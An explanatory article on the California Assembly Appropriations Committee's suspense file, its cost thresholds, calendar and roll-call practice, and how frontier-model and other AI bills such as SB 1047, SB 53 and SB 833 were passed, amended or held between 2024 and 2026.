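# The California Assembly's suspense file and its effect on AI bills

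## How does the Assembly's suspense file work?

The suspense file is a list of bills that the California State Assembly's Appropriations Committee sets aside because of what they would cost the state. The committee generally adds any bill with an estimated cost of $150,000 or more in any one year, then decides all the listed bills together at a single hearing without testimony. The Senate's Appropriations Committee has its own suspense file. In August 2026, the two committees decided 854 bills this way and held back about a quarter of them, according to the California State Association of Counties' *Legislative Update* (2026).

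Bills that regulate AI companies usually go to the suspense file because a state agency has to spend money enforcing them. The Appropriations Committee's formal job is to review costs, but it also decides which of these bills the full Assembly votes on, and often in what form, after other committees have approved their content.

### The path of a bill

A bill starts in the house of its author, the legislator who carries it. One or more policy committees, such as Judiciary or Privacy and Consumer Protection, first judge what the bill would do. If it would affect the state's finances, the Appropriations Committee reviews it next. Then it goes to the floor, where the full house votes. The second house repeats the process with its own policy committees and Appropriations Committee. A bill that passes both houses goes to the governor, who signs or vetoes it.

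An expensive bill therefore has to get off two suspense files, one in each house. A bill that began in the Senate reaches the Assembly's file second. Senate bill numbers start with SB and Assembly bill numbers with AB.

The Legislative Counsel, the legislature's law office, decides which bills count as fiscal. Under the two houses' joint rules, a bill qualifies if it appropriates money, would cause substantial state spending or revenue loss, or would substantially cut spending by removing or shifting an agency's duties. Sacramento lobbyist Chris Micheli estimates in Capitol Weekly's *Considering fiscal measures and the suspense file process* that roughly 80% of bills go before the Appropriations committees.

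### Getting onto the file

Under the Assembly Appropriations Committee's *2025-26 Committee Rules*, a bill generally moves to the suspense file if it has a fiscal effect of $150,000 or more in any fiscal year, from any fund. Gains count as well as losses, so a bill that would bring in $200,000 a year goes to the file, as does one that would cost that much.

The committee also generally sends to suspense, regardless of cost, any bill whose main purpose is to create a task force, commission, work group, pilot project, report or study. A bill that would only study AI can therefore end up on the same list as one that would regulate it. The committee generally will not schedule a pilot project bill at all unless it states measurable goals and time frames. The rules exempt a few routine money bills, such as those that pay legal claims against the state.

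A bill gets one regular hearing before it goes on the suspense file. Committee staff write an analysis estimating its fiscal effect, which the committee generally publishes before the hearing. Authors should bring all their witnesses to this hearing, even when the bill is plainly headed for suspense, because there will be no testimony later. They should also discuss only the bill's fiscal impact. Under the rules, the committee considers "all of a bill's effects and implications", but fiscal impact is the only aspect under consideration at a regular hearing.

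Bill authors can waive their presentation, and Micheli writes that they usually do. In April 2025 the Assembly committee moved 82 bills to the file in under two minutes, according to CalMatters (2025), a nonprofit news organisation. The Senate takes longer over this step because it calls for public testimony on each bill even when the author is absent.

Sending a bill to the suspense file requires a majority of the members present and voting. Members send it "without prejudice", meaning that the move implies no judgment for or against the bill.

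The bill then waits, sometimes for weeks. According to Micheli, the committee's chair and the house leadership generally make the final decisions. They take advice from committee members, staff, the minority party, authors and interest groups. The Department of Finance, the governor's budget office, also weighs in, and it has usually settled its position on many more bills by the time they reach their second house. Staff may work out amendments with the author during this period. When the bill comes back, the agenda lists it as "From Suspense File – For Vote Only". The committee takes no testimony, and the author need not attend.

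### The Senate's threshold, and an old number

The Senate and the Assembly use different cost thresholds for suspense. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Rules of Procedure* set the threshold at $50,000 in any fiscal year for costs to the General Fund, the state's main account, or to private funds. The threshold is $150,000 for special funds, which the state reserves for particular purposes. A bill that would cost the General Fund $100,000 a year would go to suspense in the Senate but, on cost alone, not in the Assembly.

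The Senate also defines fiscal impact broadly. It counts cost pressures, meaning likely demands for future spending that the bill does not itself require, and ignores revenue that might offset the costs.

Accounts of the process often give a single threshold for both committees. A 2025 CalMatters article gave it as $50,000. *Final Suspense Hearings Clear the Way for End-of-Session Action* (Szigeti, 2026), written for the state's association of special districts, gave it as $150,000, which is the correct figure for the Assembly.

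Confusion about the Assembly's threshold dates back to at least 2009, when the news site California's Capitol corrected a report that put it at $50,000. According to the site's *Correction* (2009), the threshold was $150,000 and had been since "the distant time when John Vasconcellos chaired the committee". That remark helps to date the file, because Vasconcellos was chairing the Assembly Ways and Means Committee in 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democrats Still Push for Tax Hike in Budget Battle*. The California State Archives' *Inventory of the California State Assembly Appropriations Committee Records* traces Ways and Means back to 1849 and records that the new Appropriations Committee took over its work on fiscal bills in 1995.

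The $150,000 threshold appears to be older than the committee that now applies it. Nobody has raised it for inflation, so each year it applies to bills that cost less in real terms.

### The calendar

A legislative session in California lasts two years and begins in an odd-numbered one. Suspense hearings fall just before the deadlines by which Appropriations committees must send bills to the floor. In the California Legislature's *2026 Legislative Calendar* (2026), those deadlines were:

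- January 23, for bills that began in the committee's own house in 2025 and had not yet left it;
- May 15, for bills introduced in the committee's own house;
- August 14, for all remaining bills.

The Assembly committee met the day before each of the later two deadlines. It decided Assembly bills on May 14 (Assembly Appropriations Committee, 2026) and Senate bills on August 13. It also held a smaller hearing in January for leftover bills. Citizen Portal's *Appropriations Committee dispenses with suspense file* (2026), a machine-written summary that should be read with some caution, dates that hearing to January 22 and counts 53 bills, of which 43 passed.

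August is the last chance but not the only suspense hearing, although it is usually the only one a Senate bill gets in the Assembly. Each house's committee handles its own house's bills in May and the other house's in August. Micheli writes that the two committees meet at about the same time on the same day in August so that each can check that its own house's bills are getting fair and consistent treatment.

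Bills that leave the suspense file move quickly through the remaining steps. From August 17, 2026, the calendar allowed floor sessions but almost no committee meetings. Members had until August 21 to amend bills on the floor and until August 31 to pass them, and the governor had until September 30 to act on them.

### One afternoon in August

On August 13, 2026, the committee went through 293 bills in one hearing. The agenda listed each bill's number, author and subject, but no recommendations. The chair, Buffy Wicks, a Democrat from Oakland, announced the recommendations at the hearing.

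CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2026), a transcript of the hearing, records her explaining that the committee usually holds bills because they duplicate current law or cost money that it thinks the state needs more for something else. She did not say which reason applied to which bill.

The first item was SB 501, on battery recycling, by Senator Allen. One member moved it and another seconded. Wicks then announced that, without objection, the same motion and second would serve for every other bill that was to pass that day. From there she read down the list in alphabetical order of author: number, name, subject, result. (Until recent years, Micheli notes, the committee went subject by subject, taking all the health bills together, then all the education bills, and so on.)

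She did not call the roll for each bill either. The committee's rules let it pass a bill by reusing an earlier roll call, and it has shorthand for the common voting patterns. An "A roll call" is a unanimous yes. On a "B roll call", Democrats vote yes and Republicans vote no. Micheli also lists a "C roll call", the reverse of B, which is rare. A fourth pattern, "Republicans not voting", was very common in August 2026. Members may change their recorded votes before the committee adjourns, as long as the outcome stays the same.

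The roll-call shorthand shows how much was settled before the hearing. Wicks announced that SB 1370, a wildfire bill, was out on a B roll call, then corrected herself to an A roll call without any member speaking in between.

The committee holds a bill without a motion or a roll call. For SB 601, a water quality bill that was second on the list, the chair only read out the number, author and subject and announced that it was held in committee. Micheli writes that in the Senate the chair does not read out the held bills, although the results the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) posted for the same day list them.

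The Assembly Appropriations Committee passed 94 bills unchanged, passed 119 with changes, and held 80, or 27%, according to the result list in its *Suspense File Hearing, August 13, 2026* (2026).

### What the outcomes mean

"Do pass" sends a bill to the floor as it stands.

"Do pass as amended" sends a bill to the floor on condition that the committee makes stated changes to the text. The chair reads out a one-line description of the changes, and the wording follows later. In August 2026, Wicks promised most of it for the following Monday. The changes vary widely in size. That day, the committee corrected only a drafting error in one bill and cut a proposed bond for scientific and health research to $5 billion. It made a bill on acupuncture coverage contingent on the legislature voting money for it, a common way to remove a cost from a bill while keeping the policy. It replaced the entire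 contents of a bill on hazardous waste fees with an order for a state department to write a report.

Some changes come from the legislator who carries the bill, and the list marks these as author's amendments. The committee can also amend a bill significantly without the author's consent, according to CSAC.

"Hold in committee" keeps a bill from going to the floor, which usually ends it for the session. In the first year of a session, a bill can instead become a "two-year bill", which also stops for the year, but the committee can take it up again in the second year without reintroduction. Micheli (2024), in *CA Legislative Explainer*, says that the committee takes up these bills the following January, before the deadline for bills still in their first house.

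A held bill can sometimes be revived. The committee can take any bill off the file with two days' published notice and a majority vote, but the deadlines make this hard because the committee can't vote once it is no longer allowed to meet. The houses sometimes waive their joint rules to let particular bills go before committees, as another column by Micheli in Capitol Weekly describes. More often, a bill's author starts again. If the bill dies in the first year of a session, its author can introduce the same idea under a new number in the second. If it dies in August of the second year, the author has to wait for the next session and go back through every committee.

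### Why regulating a company costs the state money

A law that regulates private companies also costs the state money, because the state needs staff to read the reports it requires, investigate breaches and go to court over them. The clearest example among AI bills is SB 53, a 2025 bill by Senator Scott Wiener that imposed safety reporting on large AI developers and became law that autumn. It reached the Assembly Appropriations Committee after votes of 12–0 in Judiciary and 10–0 in Privacy and Consumer Protection. The committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the staff analysis for the hearing of August 20, 2025, set out the costs as follows.

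| Who would pay | For what | Estimate | Compared with $150,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Justice | Handling incident reports, investigations, enforcement | $1.1 million in 2025-26 | About 7 times |
| Department of Justice | The same work in later years | $2 million a year | About 13 times |
| Government Operations Agency | A consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster | $2.5 million in total | About 8 times a year, if spread evenly over two years |
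| University of California | Running CalCompute, if the university hosted it | Unknown, potentially significant | – |
| Labor Commissioner | Enforcing protections for whistleblowers | Unknown, potentially significant | – |
| Courts | Hearing the resulting cases | Unknown; about $1,000 per courtroom hour | Reached at 150 hours in a year |

The Department of Justice's $2 million figure covered eight positions, including attorneys, analysts and IT specialists, plus outside consultants. The department told the committee that it could not absorb the cost and would need new money to carry out the bill. The total comes to about $250,000 a year per position, counting the consultants. At that rate, one new position would be enough to send a bill to the suspense file.

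Some parts of the estimate were more certain than others. The Government Operations Agency could not break down its $2.5 million figure, and committee staff put the likely cost anywhere from the high hundreds of thousands of dollars to the low millions. The agency would incur that cost only if the legislature funded CalCompute, because that part of the bill would not otherwise take effect. The university and court entries were cost pressures. Court funding does not depend on workload, so extra cases would not automatically increase state spending, but they might lead the courts to ask for more money.

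The staff also subtracted no income from these costs, although the bill allowed civil penalties of up to $10 million. Despite this uncertainty, the Justice Department's first-year figure alone exceeded the threshold for putting SB 53 on the file.

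## What happened there to the bills on the most advanced AI models?

Three Senate bills on the most advanced AI models, known as frontier models, reached the Assembly's suspense file between 2024 and 2026: SB 1047, SB 53 and SB 813. The committee held none of them. It passed SB 1047 with changes, some of which one AI company had requested.

### What SB 1047 required

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The Appropriations Committee took up the bill's July 3 text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). It applied to "covered models", meaning those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million, and to models made by giving a covered model substantial further training (fine-tuning).

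The most advanced models of the time used about a tenth of that computing power, according to an analysis by the Assembly's privacy committee reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024).

A developer of a covered model had to:

- write a safety protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm;
- be able to shut the model down completely;
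- hire an outside auditor every year from 2028;
- certify every year, under penalty of perjury, that it was complying;
- report safety incidents within 72 hours.

The bill banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". This included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

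Companies that ran large computing clusters had to check the identity of any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. They also had to publish uniform prices, as did developers who sold access to covered models.

A new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would receive developers' filings, issue guidance and charge fees to cover its costs. A five-member Board of Frontier Models would supervise it. The Attorney General could sue developers for penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones.

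### What it would have cost the state

SB 1047 reached the Appropriations Committee after passing the Senate 32–1, the privacy committee 8–0 and the Judiciary Committee 9–1. Wicks, the Appropriations chair, had voted for it as a member of the privacy committee.

According to the staff analysis for the August 7 hearing, the Government Operations Agency expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year on the Division and the Board. The Department of Technology expected to spend about $7.5 million in the first year, and about $7.4 million a year after that, on CalCompute, the public computing cluster that later reappeared in SB 53. Together these come to at least $12.5 million in the first year, more than 80 times the $150,000 threshold.

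Enforcement would add to that. The staff thought the Department of Justice might spend from the high hundreds of thousands to the low millions of dollars a year, and they could not estimate the costs to the courts.

Much of the CalCompute money was for consultants. The Department of Technology told the committee that private employers often paid AI specialists two or three times what the state did, so it expected trouble hiring them. The staff noted that the state faced a structural deficit of tens of billions of dollars over the next several years.

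The committee sent the bill to the suspense file.

### Anthropic's letter

Anthropic (2024), the San Francisco developer of the Claude models, had written to Wicks on July 23 that it did not support the bill as it stood. It promised to support the bill if the legislature made all the changes listed in the letter, but left open whether it would do so if lawmakers made only some of them.

In its letter, Anthropic objected mainly to "pre-harm enforcement". Under the July text, the state could set standards for a developer's safety protocol and sue over a breach even if nobody had been hurt. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked best, so the state might require the wrong ones. It cited its own safety policy, which had taken its leaders months to write and still proved ambiguous when the company first applied it to a product.

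Anthropic wanted the bill to rely on deterrence. Developers would have to publish a safety protocol and tell the truth about it, but they would decide what went into it. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability.

The argument against waiting to regulate is that the first harm could be enormous. The privacy committee's analysis quoted the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, which argued that regulation would almost certainly come too late if governments waited for concrete harms.

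In its letter to the chair of the committee that reviews costs, Anthropic made arguments about safety, the burden on developers and the risk of unpredictable regulation, but it did not discuss what the bill would cost the state.

### What changed

On August 15, 2024, the committee had 315 bills on its suspense file. Wicks opened the hearing by warning that the state's budget was affecting the committee's decisions. When she reached SB 1047, she announced that it would pass with author's amendments "to change reporting and auditing requirements" and to narrow the CalCompute provisions, according to CalMatters' transcript. The official result list, the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *Suspense File* (2024), records only "Do pass as amended".

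The vote was 11–3, with one member not voting. All 11 votes in favour came from Democrats and all three against from Republicans.

Wicks's description left out some of the most important changes, including the removal of the Frontier Model Division and the perjury penalties. The public got the full wording four days later, on August 19.

The table below compares Anthropic's main requests with the text the California Legislature passed. That text also includes a second round of amendments, which BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) dates to August 22, so the committee's August 15 decision may not account for every difference.

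| Anthropic's request | Final text | Likely effect on state costs |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the Frontier Model Division | Removed, but the Board stayed | Lower |
| Remove perjury penalties | Replaced with a signed statement to the Attorney General | Little |
| Limit enforcement before harm occurs | Partly: narrower penalties, but the state could still sue | Lower if it led to fewer cases |
| Count the quality of a safety protocol when judging "reasonable care" | Added | Little |
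| Remove the uniform pricing rules | Removed | Slightly lower |
| Have developers publish protocols instead of filing them with the state | Partly: developers had to publish them and send a copy to the Attorney General | Moves work to the Department of Justice |
| Exempt cheaper fine-tuning of existing models | Mostly: exempt up to $10 million | Little |
| Remove customer checks by computing clusters | Kept | None |
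| Allow 15 days to report incidents | Kept at 72 hours | None |
| Narrow the whistleblower protections | Kept broad, including for contractors | None |
| Remove the catch-all category of critical harm | Kept | None |

The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" altered what a developer had to show. Under the July text, its protocol had to provide assurance that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk. The final text required the developer to take the care that a reasonable developer would take, a standard courts already use in negligence cases. It required courts to consider the quality of the protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it and how it compared with those of similar developers.

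Not all the changes to enforcement favoured developers. The July text allowed penalties for any violation from 2026, but let courts order a developer to modify, shut down or delete a model only if it had caused harm or posed an imminent risk. The final text moved that condition from court orders to the main penalties, so the Attorney General could still go to court before anyone was hurt.

The amendments also brought the first outside audits forward from 2028 to 2026, which Anthropic had not requested.

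### Which changes saved money

The clearest saving came from a change to the CalCompute provision, which was unrelated to Anthropic's letter. The July text required the Department of Technology to create CalCompute. The amended bill only required the Government Operations Agency to set up a consortium to plan it, and only if the legislature provided money in a budget. This cut about $7.5 million from the bill's expected first-year costs, around half of the total that agencies had been able to estimate.

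Removing the Frontier Model Division probably saved money too, but the amount is hard to work out. The original estimate of $5 million to $10 million covered both the Division and the Board, and the amendments kept the Board. The Government Operations Agency took over writing regulations, and the Attorney General became responsible for receiving compliance statements and incident reports. The amendments also removed the Division's power to charge fees, so the state lost a possible source of income.

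In its revised estimate, which CalMatters also reproduces, the committee described the costs to the Government Operations Agency and the Department of Justice as unknown but potentially significant. It gave no dollar figures for these tasks.

### Did the committee remove the new regulator?

The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division, which would have done most of the daily work, but kept the Board of Frontier Models.

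The bill already included the Board when it reached Appropriations. In June 2024 the privacy committee gave the Division more power, including the power to change which models the bill covered. The committee put the Division under the Board to keep that power in check, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*.

With the Division removed, the Board would no longer oversee an agency, but it would have to approve the Government Operations Agency's regulations before they could take effect. The agency would update the definition of a covered model every year. The final text also expanded the Board from five members to nine, adding experts in weapons, AI safety and cybersecurity. The state would still have had a new body with authority over frontier AI, although a much smaller one than the July text proposed. The Attorney General would still handle enforcement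 in court.

### Who wrote the amendments?

Wicks called the amendments author's amendments, so formally they were Wiener's. Wiener said at the time that he had accepted a number of Anthropic's proposals, but not all. The overlap between the amendments and the letter supports this, especially where specific details match, such as the $10 million figure for fine-tuning.

Other changes were under discussion before Anthropic wrote to the committee. In June, Wiener promised the privacy committee to keep working on the Board's structure, the enforcement rules and the whistleblower protections, and to move CalCompute out of the Department of Technology. The public record does not show who drafted each clause, or whether Wicks or her staff made any of the changes a condition of releasing the bill.

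### The floor votes and the veto

Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reported that the Assembly would vote on August 20. Instead, the bill went through its second round of amendments on August 22. On August 21, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its drawbacks, although the company was not certain.

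The Assembly passed SB 1047 on August 28, and the Senate approved the amended version the next day. Newsom vetoed it on September 29. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

### SB 53: the audit requirement disappears

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to propose a framework for regulating frontier models. Wiener introduced another bill, SB 53, in 2025. The Senate passed it 37–0 when it dealt only with CalCompute and whistleblowers. That July, when the bill was in the Assembly, he added safety requirements for developers.

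SB 53 was closer to what Anthropic had proposed in 2024. It required large developers to publish their own safety frameworks, generally gave them 15 days to report serious incidents, and created no equivalent of the Frontier Model Division. It still went to the suspense file, and the committee released it on August 29, 2025.

The committee considered the July 17 text, which included "reporting and auditing requirements", according to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025). The final law did not require outside audits. It also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation and directed incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services instead of the Attorney General.

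Negotiations over SB 53 continued after it left the suspense file, so the file may not account for all of these changes. *SB 53* (2025), by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, records that members amended the bill again on September 5 and that the committee held another hearing on the new text on September 11. That late in the year, policy committees normally meet only to review bills that have changed substantially on the floor, which suggests that lawmakers settled some important points after the suspense hearing. This evidence does not establish when they dropped the audits, or at whose request.

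Both houses passed the bill on September 13, and Newsom signed it on September 29, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

### SB 813: an extra stop

SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, dealt with AI standards and independent assessments of AI systems. In August 2026 the committee passed it with an amendment "to remove contingency language" and sent it to the Assembly Rules Committee instead of directly to the floor.

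Contingency language makes a bill take effect only if something else happens, such as the passage of a companion bill. Removing it allows the bill to take effect independently but does not in itself save the state money.

The Rules Committee decides where bills go next, and it can still meet during the final weeks. Appropriations had also sent it a bill on self-service checkouts in 2024. For SB 813, the referral added another step before the August 31 deadline.

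Legislators can introduce bills for the next session from December 7, 2026. New bills on advanced AI with a large enough state cost would normally reach the Assembly's suspense file in time for its May 2027 hearing if they start in the Assembly, or its August 2027 hearing if they start in the Senate.

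## Which other AI and technology bills did the committee pass, change or hold?

On August 13, 2026, the committee acted on 13 AI measures, including SB 813. It passed five unchanged, passed four with changes and held four, according to the Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Suspense File Hearing* (2026). It held 31% of the AI measures, compared with 27% of all 293 measures on the file, a difference too small to show that it treated AI bills more harshly.

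| Measure | Author | Subject | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 833 | McNerney | AI in critical infrastructure | Hold |
| SB 1106 | Cabaldon | Agentic AI | Hold |
| SB 1146 | Gonzalez | Health-related digital replicas | Hold |
| SCR 82 | Niello | Workgroup on AI use | Hold |
| SB 813 | McNerney | AI standards | Pass with changes, to the Rules Committee |
| SB 867 | Padilla | Chatbots in toys | Pass, with a clearer definition of "toy" |
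| SB 951 | Reyes | Notice of job losses caused by technology | Pass, with more detail on which employers it covers |
| SB 1050 | Ashby | Synthetic (computer-generated) performers | Pass, without a reference to another bill |
| SB 300 | Padilla | Companion chatbots | Pass |
| SB 903 | Padilla | AI in psychotherapy | Pass |
| SB 947 | McNerney | Automated decisions at work | Pass |
| SB 1111 | Ashby | Digital replicas (imitations of real people) | Pass |
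| SB 1119 | Padilla | Companion chatbots and children | Pass |

### SB 833: human oversight of infrastructure

SB 833 would have required state agencies to keep a human in charge of any AI system that helped run critical infrastructure, such as dams, power supplies or emergency services. A person would have had to monitor the system in real time and approve each action in advance. If prior approval would have seriously disrupted the system, the agency could have reviewed the system's actions periodically instead.

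Each agency would also have had to name at least one employee to run this oversight. That employee would have taken annual training from the Department of Technology, assessed the agency's AI systems every year and sent the department a summary.

The Assembly Appropriations Committee's *SB 833 (McNerney)* (2025), the staff analysis for the August 2025 hearing, reports that the Department of Technology expected the bill to cost it $1.8 million in the first year and $1.5 million a year after that. The Office of Emergency Services expected to spend $4.6 million in the first year and then $2.6 million a year, mainly on six new positions, training and monitoring software.

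These two estimates total $6.4 million in the first year, about 43 times the suspense threshold. Staff thought the total for all agencies might reach tens of millions of dollars a year, depending on how many agencies used such systems and how much work each system needed. The state's fire department, CAL FIRE, told the committee it already had people overseeing its AI tools but could not say what that cost.

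Few people objected to the bill by that stage. The Senate had passed it 37–0 and the Assembly's privacy committee 15–0. The advocacy groups Oakland Privacy and the Transparency Coalition supported it. Technology companies, led by the trade group TechNet, opposed it mainly because of a section on incident reporting that McNerney agreed to remove, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 833 (McNerney)* (2025).

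That section would have applied to private companies as well as state agencies. Anyone whose conduct could materially affect critical infrastructure would have had to report serious AI failures, within four hours in the most urgent cases. Removing the section dealt with the industry's main objection, but the remaining bill regulated only the state, which would have to cover the costs.

The committee made SB 833 a two-year bill in August 2025 and held it a year later. The text had not changed since July 17, 2025, according to CalMatters' *SB 833*. It still required agencies to have their oversight in place by July 1, 2026, a deadline that had passed six weeks before the committee held the bill.

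### SB 1106: a legal definition of AI agents

SB 1106, a much smaller bill, would have defined "agentic artificial intelligence" in California law. The definition covered systems that break a goal into tasks, adjust to results without waiting for instructions, and take actions such as running code or making purchases.

The bill also would have expanded the existing duties of two state agencies. The Office of Emergency Services would have had to consider AI agents when recommending responses to AI threats to infrastructure, and the Department of Technology to include them in its yearly inventory of the high-risk automated decision systems that state agencies use or plan to use. The bill would not have placed new duties on companies.

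The definition might still have mattered to companies later, because legislators reuse definitions. California's legal definition of "artificial intelligence" took effect in January 2025, and eighteen months later it appeared in 13 code sections, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1106 (Cabaldon)* (2026).

Most of the debate was about the bill's wording. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, offered to support the bill if Cabaldon changed the definition. The June text covered only AI systems that were "stochastic", meaning their outputs involve chance, and had all three listed abilities. The group argued that this would leave out some agents already on the market. The privacy committee's staff agreed that the definition was "neither simple nor broad", and Cabaldon supplied a new one. Nobody had registered opposition by the July 1 hearing.

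The full Senate never voted on this version of SB 1106. When senators passed the bill 39–0 on May 19, it was still about data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information, according to FastDemocracy's *Data brokers*. Cabaldon replaced its contents in the Assembly.

The change of subject also makes the bill's cost hard to establish. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 1106 (Cabaldon)* (2026) estimated costs for the data broker version: a one-time $100,000 to update a state website for deleting personal data, plus rulemaking and enforcement costs. The privacy committee's analysis of the AI version marked the bill as fiscal but gave no figure.

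### Why did the committee hold them?

The committee gave no reason for holding either bill. At the start of the hearing, Wicks gave cost and duplication of current law as the usual reasons for holding bills. Cost fits SB 833, given the estimates, and duplication could fit SB 1106, which extended existing duties, but both explanations are guesses.

The other two held measures are SB 1146, on health-related digital replicas, and SCR 82, on a workgroup. SCR 82 is a concurrent resolution, which needs the approval of both houses but does not go to the governor. Workgroup proposals generally go on the suspense file regardless of cost, so SCR 82 is not necessarily expensive.

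At least three of the four held measures (SB 833, SB 1106 and SCR 82) would have given work to the state, while most of the AI bills that passed were aimed at companies or employers. One exception is SB 1288, an AI workgroup bill that the committee passed in 2024.

### What passed, and what changed

SB 1119 passed unchanged even though it would cost the state a lot. The bill would regulate chatbots to protect children and require the Attorney General to write regulations and publish an annual report on audits that chatbot operators submit. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) described the cost of the regulations as significant and the yearly cost of the report as major.

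SB 1119 had powerful supporters in the Assembly. When Wicks announced that it would pass, she asked to become a joint author, along with Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee.

The changes to the other AI bills were mostly narrow. SB 951 deals with the notice employers must give when technology eliminates jobs. The committee amended it "to further specify" how the duty applies to contractors and larger employers. That description does not make clear whether more or fewer employers would have to give notice.

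The committee also decided several bills on related technology:

- It passed two bills on data centers, one on self-driving vehicles and one on driver-assistance systems, all unchanged.
- It passed a bill on wearable recording devices, SB 1130, after limiting manufacturers' liability and adding exceptions for accessibility and employment.
- It passed a bill on government subpoenas to social media companies, SB 957, after adding exceptions for some emergencies.
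- It held a bill on internet-connected consumer products, SB 898.

### Did AI bills do worse than other bills?

The table lists the 13 measures whose subject on the result list mentions AI, a product built on AI (such as a chatbot or digital replica), automated decisions, or the replacement of workers by technology. This method is easy to repeat but can miss bills with uninformative titles.

SB 574 is a borderline case. The committee listed it as a bill on "alternative resolution providers", who settle disputes outside court, and amended it to add confidentiality and privilege protections. Neither description mentions AI, so the table leaves it out. Including it would lower the share of AI measures held from 31% to 29%. Including the four bills on data centers and vehicles instead would lower the share to 24%, which is below the rate for the whole file, so whether AI measures were held more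 often than bills overall depends on which bills are counted.

Chance could also explain the result. If the committee had held AI measures at the same rate as everything else, it would have held three or four of the 13. A random draw of 13 measures from the file would include at least four that were held about half the time. Chance would be an unlikely explanation only if the committee had held seven or more, which would happen in about 3% of random draws.

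Other differences between bills, such as the author's party, matter more than whether they concern AI. The committee held 23 of the 37 measures by Republican senators, or 62%, compared with 22% of the rest. SCR 82 was the only AI measure by a Republican. A fair test for bias against AI bills would compare them with bills of similar cost and with similar authors, and the 13 AI measures are too few for that.

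### August 2024 and August 2025

The committee treated AI bills much the same way in the two previous years. The table below shows bills chosen by the same method from the committee's lists for August 15, 2024 (Assembly Committee on Appropriations) and August 29, 2025 (Assembly Appropriations Committee, *Preliminary Results*, 2025).

| Decision | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | SB 893 (AI research hub), SB 933 (AI-generated images) | SB 69 (AI program at the Department of Justice) |
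| Two-year bill | – | SB 833 (AI in critical infrastructure) |
| Pass with changes | SB 892 (state purchases of automated decision technology), SB 896 (generative AI), SB 942 (AI transparency), SB 1047 (frontier models) | SB 7 (automated decisions at work), SB 11 (AI technology), SB 53 (frontier models) |
| Pass unchanged | SB 1120 (AI in health insurers' reviews of care), SB 1288 (AI workgroup) | SB 243 (companion chatbots), SB 503 (AI in health care) |

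Over the three Augusts, the committee made 28 decisions on AI measures, counting SB 833 twice. It passed 11 with amendments and nine without, held seven (25%), and delayed one.

The committee made substantial amendments to SB 53 at its August 2025 suspense hearing, before the September negotiations. It removed the requirement for outside audits and raised the threshold for covered developers from $100 million to $500 million. The committee did not label these changes as author's amendments, although it used that label for many other bills on the same list.

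The committee also cut back SB 7, McNerney's bill on employers' use of automated decision systems. It removed a process for workers to appeal decisions, narrowed employers' duties and added an exemption for collective bargaining agreements. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that October. McNerney returned to the subject in 2026 with SB 947, which the committee passed unchanged.

SB 243, on companion chatbots, had an easier path. The committee passed it without changes, and Newsom signed it in October 2025.

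The committee passed SB 896 with changes in 2024, and it became law. It required the Office of Emergency Services to analyse the threats that generative AI poses to infrastructure. SB 1106 was a later attempt to extend some of the work that SB 896 created.

Bill numbers start again each session, so bills on these lists need to be matched by year as well as number. The SB 1047 on the August 2026 list is about a registry of neurodegenerative diseases, and the SB 53 on the August 2024 list is about storing firearms.

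### Assembly bills in May 2025

The Assembly Committee on Appropriations reported that it passed several AI bills unchanged on May 23, 2025. They included AB 1018 on automated decision systems, AB 1405 on AI auditors, AB 489 on chatbots and health professions, AB 621 on deepfake pornography and AB 979 on a cybersecurity guide for AI.

The committee held AB 1221, a bill on workplace surveillance tools. On the same day, it passed another workplace surveillance bill, AB 1331, after amending it to allow video cameras in break rooms and cafeterias under certain conditions. The committee did not say whether the overlap between the two bills affected its decision.

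The largest change was to AB 1064, Bauer-Kahan's bill on children and AI. Her own amendments replaced a proposed state board with rules for chatbots and systems that collect children's data. By late August, the Department of Justice expected the bill to cost it about $500,000 or less, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). That figure also reflects later amendments, so it does not measure the savings from removing the board. Newsom vetoed the bill in October.

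### AB 412: held by the other committee

AB 412, another Bauer-Kahan bill, dealt with copyrighted material in the data that companies use to train generative AI. The Senate Appropriations Committee held it, also on August 13, 2026, according to the committee's *Suspense File Hearing* (2026), so it does not count towards the Assembly committee's four.

On the same day, the Senate committee passed AB 1405, the bill on AI auditors, almost fifteen months after it had left the Assembly's suspense file.

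## Is the process too secret, and does cost decide the outcome?

Critics of the suspense file complain that the public can't find out who stopped a bill or why, and that the committee stops bills for reasons other than cost. The record largely supports the complaint about secrecy. It also shows that cost affects the outcome but doesn't decide every case.

### How bills die without a "no" vote

CalMatters reported in April 2025 that 2,403 bills died in the 2023–24 session, but a majority of lawmakers voted "no" on only 25 of them. The two houses' suspense files stopped far more than 25, according to *Disappearing bills* (Kamal, 2024).

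| How the bill died | Bills | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Held on a suspense file | 1,045 | 43% |
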